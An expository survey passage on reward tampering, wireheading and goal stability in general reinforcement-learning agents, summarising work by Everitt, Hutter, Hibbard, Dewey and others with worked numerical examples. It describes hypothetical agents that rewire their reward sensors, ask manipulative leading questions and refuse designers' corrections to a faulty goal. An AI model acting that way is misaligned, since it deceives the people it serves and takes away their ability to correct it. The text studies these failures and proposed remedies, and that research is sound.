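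*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the pebble-collecting agent with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. The comparison is fair, because if the pebble collector would learn any useful skill, it would also learn how to stop people from reclaiming the beaches. Vamplew and colleagues criticise Silver and his co-authors for calling for such agents to be built without discussing safety or suggesting a reward that would suit human interests.

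Their technical objection is that a single number can't represent every way of balancing several goals. Suppose a factory can choose between three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for output and safety. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, one of the first two policies always gets at least 5 and the third always gets 4, so the third never maximises the reward. Yet a manager who judges a policy by its lower score would choose the third.

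This limitation comes more from weighted averages than from reward. The reward could be the lower of the two scores, because AIXI's environments may base a reward on the entire history. A strict priority for safety is harder to express. If output should matter only when choosing between equally safe policies, no finite weight on safety is large enough, because the agent would still accept a sufficiently small risk of an accident for more output.

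*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes when a reward that depends only on the current situation can represent a goal. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about timing. One axiom requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which rules out the view that happiness and justice have no common measure. An agent that maximises expected utility must satisfy the same four axioms, so replacing reward with utility doesn't remove the restrictions those axioms impose.

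Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each goal. They imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system with separate goals could detect that the right trade-off is uncertain, then ask a person or shut down safely. It could also explain afterwards which goal it sacrificed. They concede that a superintelligent agent might still deceive its overseers. Separate rewards may help with poorly chosen measures, but they don't prevent tampering, since an agent that can overwrite one reward can probably overwrite several.

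Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks whether reward is enough to teach an agent to design reinforcement learning agents. People can do this, so an artificial general intelligence should be able to do it too. Alexander describes an environment that asks the agent for the code of a child agent and gives a reward equal to the child's score on some measure of ability, such as a computable approximation of Legg–Hutter intelligence. The agent must use a prescribed number of keystrokes for each design, because otherwise it might submit trivial designs repeatedly. For example, if a child that scores 1 takes 10 keystrokes and a child that scores 2 takes 100, then 1,000 keystrokes earn a total reward of 100 with the trivial design and 20 with the better one.

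Alexander doesn't make a safety argument, but the keystroke rule prevents a case of reward hacking that the designer happened to foresee. The proposed reward depends only on the child's ability, so it would favour a child that resists shutdown over a harmless one with a slightly lower score.

### Utility over histories

Even if reward is enough for intelligence, it may not be necessary. We can replace the sum of rewards with any function $U$ that gives a number to each possible history:

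$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}\,a)\; U(h) .$$

The sum runs over the complete histories $h$ that could follow from the present one, and $P$ is calculated on the assumption that the agent will also choose its later actions well. AIXI is the special case where $U(h)$ is the total of the rewards in $h$.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey studied general agents that do not maximise a reward signal. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) summarises his objection to reward maximisers, which is that they will take control of whatever generates their reward.

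A utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) regard this as the main advantage of utility functions over reward. For instance, the designers could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the agent holds a piece of paper in front of its camera. However, they would have to foresee each trick and describe it in terms of motor commands and camera images. A utility function that depends only on observations gives no protection against such tricks, as in the example of the goal-seeking agent with the delusion box.

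The freedom to choose $U$ also makes it harder to define intelligence. Everitt and colleagues note that every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives full utility whenever the latest action is what that policy would do. Even a policy of doing nothing has a utility function that it maximises perfectly. We can still define intelligence relative to a particular utility function $u$, by averaging the expected utility in all computable environments:

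$$\Upsilon_u(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu,u} .$$

But we learn little from this score unless we know $u$. In Legg and Hutter's original measure, each environment's reward defines the goal, so a single score covers many goals. Without a reward signal, somebody has to supply the goal separately.

### Learning what to value

Writing down everything people care about is difficult, so Dewey proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. This value learner considers a pool of possible utility functions and has a rule $P(U \mid h)$ for how probable each one is after a history $h$. It chooses

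$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}\,a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h) .$$

The online post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions in that future. The agent therefore has a reason to find out what people want before it acts. The post's example is a drone that can bring you a sandwich at home or at work.

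Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.6 to your wanting the sandwich at home and 0.4 to your wanting it at work. It always reaches your office but reaches your home only half the time. A sandwich is worth 1 in the right place and 0 in the wrong place. Flying to the office immediately has an expected value of 0.4. Asking you first has an expected value of $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, so the drone asks.

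Suppose the drone can also ask a leading question to which everybody answers "at work". If $P(U \mid h)$ is updated as though the answer were sincere, the drone expects to become certain that you want the sandwich at work, where it can always deliver. The leading question is then worth 1, and the drone prefers it to an honest one. If the update instead treats the answer as uninformative, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the leading question is worth only 0.4.

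Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies when agents that learn values have this kind of problem, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. In the drone's case, we can prevent the problem by requiring that no action change the expected probabilities of the utility functions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \mid h) \,\big|\, h_{<t}\,a\big] = P(U \mid h_{<t}) \quad \text{for every } a .$$

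An honest question satisfies this condition because the drone still expects "at home" with probability 0.6 before it hears the answer. A leading question violates the condition if the drone takes the answer at face value. Applying Bayes' rule correctly always satisfies it, as long as what you want doesn't depend on what the drone does. Dewey's proposal doesn't specify what counts as evidence about human preferences, so the designers still have to specify this correctly.

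### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent that cares about the state of the world instead of what it observes. It begins with a training period in which it learns a model of its environment. It picks the program $q$ that best combines a high prior probability with a good fit to the history:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q) .$$

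The program $q_0 = \lambda(h)$ has internal states $z$, which represent things in the world that the agent may not see directly. The agent's utility is its average over these states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z) .$$

Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He believes they are resting happily in the kitchen, although he can't see or hear them. His wish for them to be happy is about the dogs, not his impressions of them. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy this wish, because he would know it was a film.

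Hibbard tests the idea on two small invented environments. In the simpler one, a hidden bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever the bit it chose on the previous step matches the hidden bit. It normally sees the hidden bit, but it has a switch that replaces what it sees with a bit of its own choice. When it turns the switch on and then off during training, it sees the old value again, so it can learn that the hidden bit exists separately from its observations.

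With the switch off, the agent can predict the hidden bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is $\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$. If it leaves the switch on, it loses track of the hidden bit and its average utility falls to 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the switch off. Controlling what it sees doesn't help, because its utility depends on matching the hidden bit, and it needs accurate observations to do that.

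Hibbard acknowledges that these are two examples and not a theorem about a broad class of agents. The argument also applies only if the environment remains partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so the argument does not rule out self-delusion.

If the agent keeps learning after the training period, it also matters which model it uses to judge an imagined future. If it uses the model it would hold by then, it might raise its utility by faking evidence that leads it to a more favourable model. Using its present model would remove this incentive. In Hibbard's two examples the model stays fixed, so the present and future models are the same.

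The biggest difficulty is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model that the goal refers to. They have to describe what they care about, for example "John Smith is healthy", and hope that the description matches the right part of the model the agent later learns. Hibbard expects this to work for agents in the physical world, where designers know a good deal about what the model will contain, but not in arbitrary environments. In the earlier magic box example, the designers could specify the number on the display as the goal, so the agent wouldn't have to infer from its rewards whether the display or the camera image matters. But if the description matches the camera image in the learned model, the agent will again have a reason to put a piece of paper in front of the lens.

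### Knowledge as the goal

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents need no description of anything people care about. In the version that Hibbard describes, the agent's utility depends only on its history at some fixed step $m$:

$$u(h) = -\rho(h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent's prior gave to these observations, given its actions. The agent prefers observations that it considered improbable. If an experiment has only one possible result, as when the agent writes its own observations with the delusion box, its expected utility is −1. An experiment with two equally probable results has expected utility −1/2, and one with eight has −1/8.

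If all of the agent's hypotheses are deterministic programs, an improbable observation is also informative, because it rules out every program that predicted something else. This no longer holds if the hypotheses include real chance. Watching tosses of a fair coin for ever then scores very well, even if the agent already knows that the coin is fair. An agent that instead measured how much its beliefs about the environment change, as Mentee does when it decides whether to ask for help, would have no reason to keep watching.

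Curiosity of this kind could harm other people. For example, the agent might consider eight explanations of a disease equally probable. A laboratory test would rule out half of them, and a trial that injures patients would identify the right one. The agent chooses the trial, since the trial scores −1/8, the test scores −1/2, and the formula doesn't count injuries. Energy, equipment and freedom from interruption also help with experiments, so the agent has the usual reasons to acquire them. It might keep people around because they are hard to predict, but their unpredictability would also be a reason to experiment on them.

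All the utilities in this formula are negative, so if death has utility 0, the agent would prefer death to any observation, just as the reward maximiser does when its rewards are negative. Everitt and colleagues use $1 - \rho(h)$ instead, in a setting without missing probability. This utility is never negative, so it would remove the preference for death.

### AIXI with a general utility function

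Wyeth and Hutter develop the mathematics for a version of AIXI that can maximise many different utility functions. The environment no longer has to provide rewards. A utility function $u$ gives a number of at least 0 to every infinite history and, if we treat missing probability as death, to every finite one. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture:

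$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \int u \; dP_{\xi^{\pi}} .$$

$P_{\xi^{\pi}}$ is the probability distribution over finite and infinite histories that results when the policy $\pi$ interacts with the mixture $\xi$. The integral generalises the weighted sum to cover infinite histories, of which there are uncountably many.

Some utility functions have no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Pressing it at step 10 is worth 0.9, and at step 100 it is worth 0.99. Whenever the agent presses the button, it would have done better to wait one more step, but if it never presses it, it gets 0.

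Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if $u$ is continuous, meaning that any two histories that agree for long enough have almost equal utilities. Discounted reward satisfies this condition because rewards in the distant future have little weight. The utility function in the button example doesn't, because never pressing the button and pressing it very late produce histories that agree for a very long time but whose utilities are not close.

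If missing probability represents ignorance and not death, the agent has to evaluate a gamble without knowing all the odds. Suppose it is going to see either red, with utility 1, or blue, with utility 0.4. Its model gives red a probability of 0.5 and blue 0.3, and makes no prediction with the remaining 0.2. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for utilities of at least 0 is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge b)\, db .$$

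We integrate, over all utility levels $b$, the probability that the model guarantees to outcomes with a utility of at least $b$. Both colours have a utility of at least 0.4, so the guaranteed probability is 1 up to that level. Between 0.4 and 1, only red has a high enough utility, and its guaranteed probability is 0.5. The integral is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. We get the same result by giving all the missing probability to blue, the worse outcome.

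| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4$ | 0.62 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4$ | 0.70 |
| Rescaling the known probabilities to add to 1 | $0.62 / 0.8$ | 0.775 |

An agent that could get a utility of 0.65 for certain would refuse this gamble on the first reading and accept it on the other two. An agent using the Choquet integral assumes the worst of the outcomes it considers possible, and death isn't one of them here.

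Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the same value as ordinary AIXI when the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst continuation is then an endless series of zeros, which, like death, adds nothing to the total. The two values can differ when every possible reward is above 0, as in the earlier choice between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a perilous one with a reward of 2. If missing probability means death, the safe policy is better, with a value of 1 against 2/3. The Choquet integral instead counts the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step after the model stops predicting. This raises the value of the perilous policy to 4/3, so the agent prefers it, which is reckless if the missing probability really does represent death.

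On the other hand, adding a constant to every reward no longer changes the agent's choice, because the Choquet integral is taken only over histories that never end. The reversal that made Martin and colleagues' agent seek death therefore doesn't occur.

Wyeth and Hutter also study how closely a computer could approximate these values. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can print rising estimates that converge to it. They prove that the Choquet value of the best policy has this property if $u$ is continuous and both $u$ and the environment are lower semicomputable. The ordinary value is generally not lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative and death is worth 0.

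We can't know from a rising series of estimates how much further it will rise, so we can't use the estimates alone to determine which of two actions is better. Wyeth and Hutter point out that their theorem doesn't directly improve the existing results on approximating AIXI, which need only a weaker property. They call their analysis exploratory and accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Designers can use their framework to specify a goal other than reward, but the theorems don't identify a utility function that would be safe.

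### One offer to rewrite the goal

A well-chosen utility function is of little use if the agent replaces it. Everitt and colleagues model this by having each action specify both what the agent does in the world and the utility function $u_{t+1}$ it will have at the next step. They assume the agent can change its utility function in any way at any time.

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the text interface lets it also type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Whether it wants to do this depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three possibilities:

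$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\Big] \\
\text{ignorant:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_{1:k})\Big] \\
\text{realistic:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_{1:k})\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $h_{1:k}$ is the history up to and including step $k$. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use the one they have now. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the agent will keep choosing its moves as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ accounts for a changed agent choosing differently.

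Suppose good chess has an average utility of 0.6 per step under the original utility function. An agent with the constant utility function has no preference between moves, so suppose it plays at random and averages 0.1 under the original function. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled between 0 and 1, the agents evaluate the command as follows.

| Agent | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Choice |
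|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | accepts |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.15$ | refuses |

The hedonistic agent accepts the constant utility function because it counts a utility of 1 as success. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing this function is an optimal policy for the agent. Afterwards, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down, and they leave open when each would happen. It would at least have a reason to stop people from restoring the old function, since it would count the lower utilities that followed as a loss.

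The ignorant agent sees no difference, because it expects to go on playing good chess either way. It might therefore accept by accident and ruin its play. AIXI seems to be this kind of agent. Its formula takes the maximum over actions at every later step, so AIXI expects to keep choosing the best action, and no action in the model can change how it chooses.

The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, and it judges this outcome by its current utility function, under which winning still matters. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with an optimal policy for the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation it reaches. The agent can still accept harmless changes, such as a faster program that plays the same moves. The designers therefore don't need a penalty for self-modification,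 and such a penalty might also discourage useful improvements.

Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind will not modify itself if it makes only changes that are strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues drop this condition. Their result applies to every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas Hibbard's shows only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification. That weaker result also holds for the ignorant agent.

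The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change to itself would do. A real agent would have to learn this and could damage itself by predicting wrongly. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent, not changes to its inputs. If the chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, it will not replace this goal with the constant 1, but it may still alter the chess program so that every move brings a reward of 1. A realistic reward maximiser therefore keeps its goal and the same incentive to tamper with its inputs.

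### When the original goal is wrong

Suppose the designers mistakenly gave the chess agent a utility function that rewards capturing pieces instead of winning, and they now offer to correct it. This original function assigns 0.7 per step to the agent's present play and 0.3 to play aimed at winning. Accepting the correction is therefore worth $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.34$, less than the 0.7 it gets by keeping the original function, so the agent refuses.

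The agent refuses the correction for the same reason it refused the constant utility function. Either change would make its future self worse at achieving its present goal, and its value function doesn't account for what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with corrigibility. Goal stability is desirable only if the initial goal is right or gives the agent a reason to accept corrections.

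By the same reasoning, if occasional random exploration lowers the agent's expected utility, the agent has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't explore. Everitt and colleagues also warn that if designers implement value learning as a series of changes to the utility function, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning.

Dewey's formula avoids this last problem because its overall objective never changes. That objective can be written as a single utility function, $\bar U(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$, where the history $h$ includes new information about human preferences. A realistic agent with this objective has no reason to stop learning, since learning helps it to score well. However, it would protect a faulty rule for interpreting the evidence. For example, the sandwich drone might take the answer to its leading question at face value, and its designers might offer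 to install a better rule. The drone would assign a value of 1 to keeping the old rule and at most 0.7 to asking honestly, so it would refuse the update.

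## Treating the reward as evidence that can be corrupted

A reward is much easier to supply than a utility function, because designers can score an agent's behaviour without writing down everything they care about. Several proposals therefore keep the reward but change how the agent uses it. The agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designers want, rather than as something to maximise, and has to allow for the possibility that this evidence is wrong.

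### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent in a world with finitely many states, a much narrower setting than AIXI's. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which measures what the designers actually care about. The agent sees only an observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

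where the corruption function $C_s$ describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent. In most states it may change nothing. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. The same function can represent a software bug, a hijacked reward channel or a badly chosen measure, so the model covers both reward hacking and reward tampering. An agent's *regret* is the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the world from the start.

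Without any assumptions about $C$, no agent can guarantee good results. Suppose the robot's sensor reports a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 in the kitchen, where the robot bakes cakes. Two hypothetical worlds would produce these same readings.

| World | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen | Wrong report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.7 | shower |
| Second | 1 | 0.3 | kitchen |

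Each true reward in the second world is 1 minus the true reward in the first. The robot sees the same reports in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both, and its two true rewards always add up to 1 per step. It loses 0.7 per step in the first world if it stays in the shower, and the same amount in the second if it stays in the kitchen. If it divides its time equally between the two rooms, it loses 0.35 per step in either world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

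The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, each world has a mirror image of this kind, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because under these conditions the observed reward has no connection with the true one.

They therefore add restrictions. The designers may have secured some safe states where the reward is reliable, and at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. The agent can also reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, an agent that maximises observed reward can do almost as badly as possible, and so can one that maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. In one class of such worlds with 100 risky states, the worst long-run regret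 of either agent is 0.99 per step.

The second agent fails because its evidence about a state comes only from being in that state. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best under its prior. In some other world in the class, the agent would receive exactly the same reports, but the state it chose would be corrupt and nearly worthless. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such an agent would fail. An agent that knew exactly how the reports were corrupted could correct them.

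### Reports from other states

A person in the kitchen could tell the robot what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* feedback. While the agent is in state $s$, it receives a report $\hat R_s(s')$ about a state $s'$, which may be different from $s$.

In their smallest example, there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent receives a report only on the state it is in, which is 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, the agent receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports are (0, 1). If the true rewards were anything else, both states would have to be corrupt, so (0, 1) must be right.

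In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can get a report of it from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough, because at least three of them are correct. If this holds for every state and the agent can always get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. The long-run average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward then goes to zero. Learning may take very long. For 100 states, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two states, the bound in the proof is about 21 trillion steps, though it assumes that the agent moves at random.

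All this assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the report describes. The assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a supervisor who mistakenly believes that robots ought to shower, because every report would then contain the same mistake and the majority would be wrong. The model also keeps the corruption function fixed. An agent that could change it might corrupt all five reports. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open, including the delusion box.

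### Choosing at random among good options

When no such cross-checks are available, the agent can optimise the observed reward less strongly. Everitt and colleagues take the idea of a *quantilising* agent from Jessica Taylor. This agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there.

Suppose there are 100 states. Two are corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. In the other 98, the observed reward equals the true reward, and the values are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98. An agent that goes to a state with the highest observed reward gets a true reward of 0 for ever. An agent that chooses at random from the 20 states with the highest observed rewards has a 90 per cent chance of choosing one of the 18 that are not corrupt, and the average true reward of those 18 is 0.895. Its expected true reward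 is therefore $0.9 \times 0.895 \approx 0.81$.

| States to choose from | Chance of a corrupt state | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Top 5 | 40% | 0.58 |
| Top 10 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Top 20 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 50 | 4% | 0.72 |
| All 100 | 2% | 0.49 |

A larger pool has a smaller share of corrupt states, but the uncorrupted states it adds are worse. The best size here is 20, but the designers could only choose it if they knew roughly how many states were corrupt. Even with a pool of 20, one agent in ten would stay in a corrupt state permanently.

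In an easy world $\mathcal{S}$ with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, of which at most $q$ are corrupt, the best threshold for the proof is $1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$. The long-run regret per step is then at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\Big)^2 .$$

For two corrupt states in 100, the threshold is 0.86 and the bound is 0.26. If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the bound falls to 0.06. The 100-state case doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, which exclude states worth exactly 0, but with the same threshold the agent would choose from 15 states and could expect about 0.80.

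Randomising helps because reported rewards tend to be high where they are corrupted. The robot prefers to be in the shower because the reward reported there is inflated. If corruption were unrelated to which states the agent preferred, randomising would not help.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. If one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1 and 99 other actions all lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantilising agent picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of reaching the honest one. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to worlds where the agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. The extended agent chooses among policies that draw their reward from different states. Its guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as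 unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Goal tiles gave 0.9 and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged about 0.92 in observed reward but 0.03 or less in true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, depending on the threshold. With one goal tile, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, less than the 0.45 they would have got by choosing the goal tile and the corrupt tile equally often.

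Quantilisation therefore needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones. This may often be true of simple reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, but circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. A quantilising agent could give up that 20 per cent and choose from many winning policies. Tampering may yield far more reward than doing the intended task, but Everitt and colleagues think it may also require rare and very deliberate sequences of actions. A more capable agent would presumably find more of these sequences. If 15 of the top 20 options were corrupt, a random choice among them would be worth at most 0.25. Cohen and colleagues include quantilisation among the approaches that concern them.

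### A constraint on what the agent expects to observe

In value reinforcement learning, the agent can choose to corrupt its own reward. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It has a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions, one of which is the true one, and it uses the reward to learn which. For any state $s$ that might result from its action, it can ask two questions about a reward $r$:

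$$\begin{aligned}
B(r \mid s): \quad & \text{how probable is it that the sensor will report } r\,? \\
C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u): \quad & \text{how probable is it that } s \text{ is really worth } r\,?
\end{aligned}$$

If the sensor is accurate, the two probabilities should be the same. If the agent has rewired the sensor so that it always reports 1, then $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1, while $C(1 \mid s)$ still depends on what the agent believes about the true utility function.

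Treating the reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that takes every report at face value behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. Their example is a chess agent that is unsure whether it should avoid losing. A loss is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. A level game is worth 0 either way.

| Action | $B(1 \mid s)$ | $C(1 \mid s)$ | Value if the agent believes the report |
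|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor rewired to report 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The agent prefers to lose and rewire the sensor. When the sensor then reports 1, the agent will believe that losing was the goal all along. Like the sandwich drone that asks a leading question, it changes its evidence to favour the goal that is easiest to satisfy.

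The remedy is to permit only *consistency-preserving* actions, meaning those for which $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might follow. This rules out the last action in the table, because 1 is not equal to 1/3. For the remaining actions, the agent's expected belief about the utility function after seeing the reward is the same as its belief before, which is the condition that Armstrong's work suggested for the drone. The value of an action then simplifies to

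$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s) .$$

The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The agent can still learn, because an honest report may change its beliefs in a direction it couldn't predict.

The designers need a prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensor is accurate, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering or recognise them in the agent's model of the world. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating $C$ from a few states in which the designers are sure that nobody has interfered with the sensor. In a toy test with ten possible utility functions and seven levels of reward, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor.

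It is harder to see how to do this for an agent with a rich model of the world, where small errors could make $B$ and $C$ disagree about honest actions too. Everitt and Hutter leave open how sensitive their result is to such errors and whether it extends to a sequence of actions. The constraint also permits some pointless tampering. The chess agent could keep the game level and rewire its sensor to report 0, because an unmodified sensor would also report 0. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't tamper without an incentive.

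A more serious difficulty is that one of the possible utility functions may assign utility to the sensor reading itself. Such a function always fits the observed rewards, as the camera model did in Cohen's example. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior weight may be too small to matter, but they don't prove this.

### Two paths to a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several remedies using *causal influence diagrams*. These have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when making it.

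Their main example is a grid in which the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, not rocks. Two numbers, stored on tiles in the grid, set the agent's reward for each diamond and each rock. They start out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects both numbers. If the agent steps on a number's tile, that number switches between −1 and 1.

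Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the resulting positions of the rocks and diamonds, $\Theta_2$ the resulting pair of numbers and $R_2$ the next reward. The diagram then contains two paths from the action to the reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{moving things:} \quad & A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \\
\text{changing the numbers:} \quad & A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2
\end{aligned}$$

An agent can use something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The second path therefore makes tampering a possible means, but it doesn't prove that the agent will tamper. For instance, an agent that gets the maximum reward whatever it does has no reason to. If the diagram is correct, a remedy that breaks every path through tampering removes the incentive, however capable the agent is.

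One way to break the path is to plan with the current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step 1 the agent scores all imagined futures with $\Theta_1$, the numbers it has now. This removes the arrow $\Theta_2 \to R_2$, and nothing the agent does can alter $\Theta_1$, which is already in the past. But one longer path remains:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3 .$$

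The numbers at step 2 will guide the agent's next action, so an agent that foresees this protects them even when they are wrong, as the realistic chess agent did with its utility function. The designers can also remove the arrow $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ by making the agent plan as though it would go on using $\Theta_1$, like the ignorant chess agent.

| Agent | Arrows removed | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
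| Ordinary reward maximiser | none | sets both numbers to 1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Plans with current numbers and foresees their effect on later actions | $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ | leaves the number tiles alone but avoids the user |
| Plans with current numbers and ignores their effect on later actions | $\Theta_2 \to R_2$ and $\Theta_2 \to A_2$ | neither avoids the user nor visits the number tiles |

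Ignorance is a weakness in the chess agent, but it is useful when the designers may need to correct an agent's goal. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the two designs based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

The third agent also has a drawback. It acts only on the present numbers, so it might push a diamond into a corner where nobody can retrieve it, just before the user tells it to collect diamonds.

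The agent's lack of incentive to tamper with the numbers depends on the designers' assumption that certain arrows are absent. They assume that the numbers are private, so that they affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the numbers, the agent may have an incentive to change them to look cooperative. For the agent that foresees the effect of new numbers, the designers must also assume that the numbers contain no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with them to see how the user reacts and learn from that.

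### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and give it false observations. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only the four nearest tiles in one direction, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can visit a special tile to, in effect, tape a picture of a diamond to its lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles in its view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

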